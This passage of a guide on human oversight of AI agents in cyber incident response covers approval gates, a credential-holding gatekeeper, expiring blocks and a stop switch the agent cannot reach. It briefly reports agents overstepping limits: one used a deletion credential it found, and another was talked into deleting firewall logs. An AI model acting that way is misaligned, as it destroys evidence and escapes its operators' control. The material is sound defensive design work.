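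Software needs to block traffic across the whole company only when many machines are in trouble at once, because it already isolates single machines by itself, up to a cap. The cause may be an attack or a faulty detector like the one that locked out Entra users, and a person is better placed to tell which. There is still a good argument for letting software impose the wider block, since ransomware can encrypt everything in minutes, and the right choice could reasonably depend on the time of day. The wholesaler could let the software block traffic for a few minutes without approval at three in the morning, when nobody is packing furniture, but a hospital is busy at all hours.

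Restoring a system from a backup can cause harm, even though it returns the system to an earlier, working state. Intruders often go unnoticed for weeks, so last week's backup may contain their tools. Restoring also loses any data recorded since the backup. If the backup ran at 02:00 and the server failed at 10:00, eight hours of orders disappear, and deciding whether staff can enter them again takes the warehouse manager's judgment. It is best to let the software restore the backup to a separate machine and scan it without approval, but require approval before it switches users over.

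The wholesaler could have let software delete data after approval, but a credential that permits deletion is a hazard as long as it exists. At PocketOS, an agent found one in an unrelated file and used it. The ability to delete adds almost nothing during an incident, because quarantining a malicious file or disabling an account stops the harm just as well. The Australian agency and its partners similarly recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

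The wholesaler's lawyer sends the notice to the regulator for a different reason. In it, the company states what it knows and when it learned it, and a lawyer who only clicks "approve" on a fluent draft may not have established either. NIST's guidance also leaves contact with regulators to designated people who act with management's approval.

### Permissions that enforce the modes

The company has to build the modes into each agent's permissions, because an agent can ignore a table in a policy document. The Australian agency and its partners advise giving each agent its own identity and keys, and refusing any agent that is not on a register. They also suggest dividing the work between roles, such as a reader that gathers information and an actuator that makes changes.

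At the wholesaler, the agent that reads logs and email can do nothing except read and file requests. A gatekeeper, which is a small ordinary program with no language model in it, holds the credentials. An approved action goes through these steps:

1. The agent files a request with the action, the target and its reasons.
2. The gatekeeper looks up the action's mode. The agent cannot choose or change it.
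3. The gatekeeper shows the exact action to a named person, who approves it from their own account after signing in again.
4. The gatekeeper checks that the request still matches what the person approved, and obtains a credential that works for that action on that target for five minutes.
5. A tested script carries out the action, and the gatekeeper records the result.

If the agent swaps the credit controller's account for the finance director's after the approval, the request fails at the fourth step. An approval given in the morning cannot authorise an action in the afternoon. The international guidance warns about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an intruder can later exploit an outdated "allow".

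The same document gives an example of what goes wrong without such a program. A company gives an update agent broad rights to change files on its machines. A malicious insider with no special rights asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. At the wholesaler, the agent would be unable to delete the logs because no script for that exists.

The gatekeeper becomes the most valuable program in the company to an intruder, so it should be short enough for one person to read in full, and any change to it should require two people.

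### Containment that expires

A containment can also be set to expire after a fixed time unless a person confirms it, which limits the harm from a false alarm that nobody notices. Suppose the software wrongly cuts off the wholesaler's payment server at 23:00, and each hour offline costs 50,000. The mistake costs 400,000 if staff find out at 07:00, but only 37,500 if the containment expires after 45 minutes. Because mistakes cost less with a time limit, the software can also act on weaker evidence.

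The limit has to leave time to reach someone. Suppose the software rings people one after another, and each answers within ten minutes 80% of the time. If their absences are unrelated, the chance that none of *k* people answers is

0.2*ᵏ*

The chance that nobody answers is 20% with one person on the list, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. These figures assume that absences are independent, but they are often related. On New Year's Eve all three people may be at the same party, and a telephone fault affects everyone on the list. Calling three people in turn takes 30 minutes, which leaves 15 for whoever answers to look at the evidence. Calling all three at once would save 20 minutes but wake three people for each false alarm, which is justified for the payment server but excessive for a laptop.

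An expiring block can also let a real intruder back in, so what happens when it expires should depend on the action. A laptop can stay isolated until the morning, because a mistake there does little harm. For the payment server, the software can replace the full block with a narrower one that stops only the traffic intruders use. An intruder who discovers the time limit might wait it out, so a second alarm about the same server within a day should trigger a longer block and a call to everyone on the list.

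The timer belongs in the firewall or login system that enforces the block. If it runs inside the playbook and the playbook crashes, the block stays in place. A confirmation should also set a new end time, such as noon the next day, or forgotten blocks will build up.

### When nobody answers

Actions that wait for approval need a fallback too, because waiting forever is also a decision. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts applies the same principle. The wholesaler can choose a fallback for each action in advance:

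| Action waiting for approval | What the software does when the call list runs out |
|---|---|
| Publish an update | Posts a fixed sentence that a person wrote beforehand |
| Suspend an administrator | Suspends the account for an hour, if at least two other administrators can still sign in |
| Block traffic company-wide | Keeps isolating single machines up to the cap, and keeps calling |
| Restore from backup | Prepares and scans the restored copy, and leaves the live system alone |

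Suspending an administrator's account is the only action that goes ahead in full if nobody responds. Ten minutes is already a long time to leave an intruder with that much access, and the condition about other administrators prevents a complete lockout. Some companies will prefer not to suspend the account by default. For example, a company whose administrator accounts also run machinery may be better off keeping the account active with reduced rights.

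The two actions reserved for people have no automatic fallback. When a regulator must be notified, the software can only keep reminding the lawyer and then a named deputy. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline usually leaves enough time for that, but a bank with a four-hour deadline needs a lawyer on call.

### A stop control outside the agent's reach

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) puts the response to an agent's mistakes inside the agent itself. After each step, the agent checks its actions against rules written in ordinary language, for example to see whether it has just copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on three kinds of agent, the system detected more than 90% of incidents and repaired more than 95%.

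That is an easy way to catch slips. But it relies on the agent to recognize its own mistakes, and an agent deceived by planted text may see nothing wrong with its actions. A company therefore needs a second way to stop the agent without relying on the agent itself.

At the wholesaler, this is a switch in the gatekeeper. When an analyst presses it, the gatekeeper refuses all further requests from the agent and cancels those in the queue. It then revokes the agent's credentials and shuts down the agent's process, along with any other agents it has started. The refusal comes first because it takes effect immediately, while revoking a sign-in token may take longer. Blocks already in force stay until they expire or a person lifts them, so that stopping a faulty agent does not release intruders it had correctly contained.

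Any analyst should be able to press the switch without giving a reason. Restarting should be harder, and the October practices are a sensible model. Before a restart, the incident lead would have staff test the monitors, permissions and switch, then replay the events that led to the stop.

The three agencies want operators to have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, but the wholesaler needs to adapt this policy. A needless shutdown in a laboratory usually wastes some research time, whereas at the wholesaler an intruder could switch off part of the defence by breaking the monitor. The agent should still stop, since nobody can see what it is doing. The scripted playbook that isolates laptops should keep running, because it has no model for an intruder to deceive and its cap limits the damage.

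### Records and drills

The gatekeeper should record every request, including those it refuses, in storage that the agent cannot write to. Each record needs to include the evidence the agent read, the model version, the screen the approver saw, the command and its result. Refused requests are especially worth keeping because an agent that repeatedly requests actions outside its role may be faulty or following planted instructions.

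Investigators will depend on this record because an AI system may give a different output under similar conditions, a difficulty that participants raised at the NIST workshop. They should compare it with the logs of the systems the agent acted on because, as the TechRadar piece argues, an agent's account of itself is only a claim.

Keeping full records also puts customers' data and stray passwords in one place. The National Law Review advises companies to make their record-keeping consistent with their privacy and retention rules before an incident. After some months, the wholesaler could delete the text the agent read and keep the requests and approvals for longer, though an investigation that starts late would then have less evidence.

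Any of these mechanisms can stop working without anyone noticing, so the company has to test them, and occasional tests are weak evidence that they work. A stop control that fails 53% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row. Four passes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than 53%. After 365 successful tests, that upper limit falls to 0.8%.

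The wholesaler can therefore have software test the automated controls every night. It would isolate a spare laptop and check that the block expires on time, then stop a dummy agent and confirm that the gatekeeper refuses its next request. People can't drill every night, so quarterly exercises should concentrate on what only they can do. One exercise could phone the people on the call list at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Another could switch off the gatekeeper and have analysts isolate a laptop by hand, since Nelson and colleagues want responders to have a manual option.
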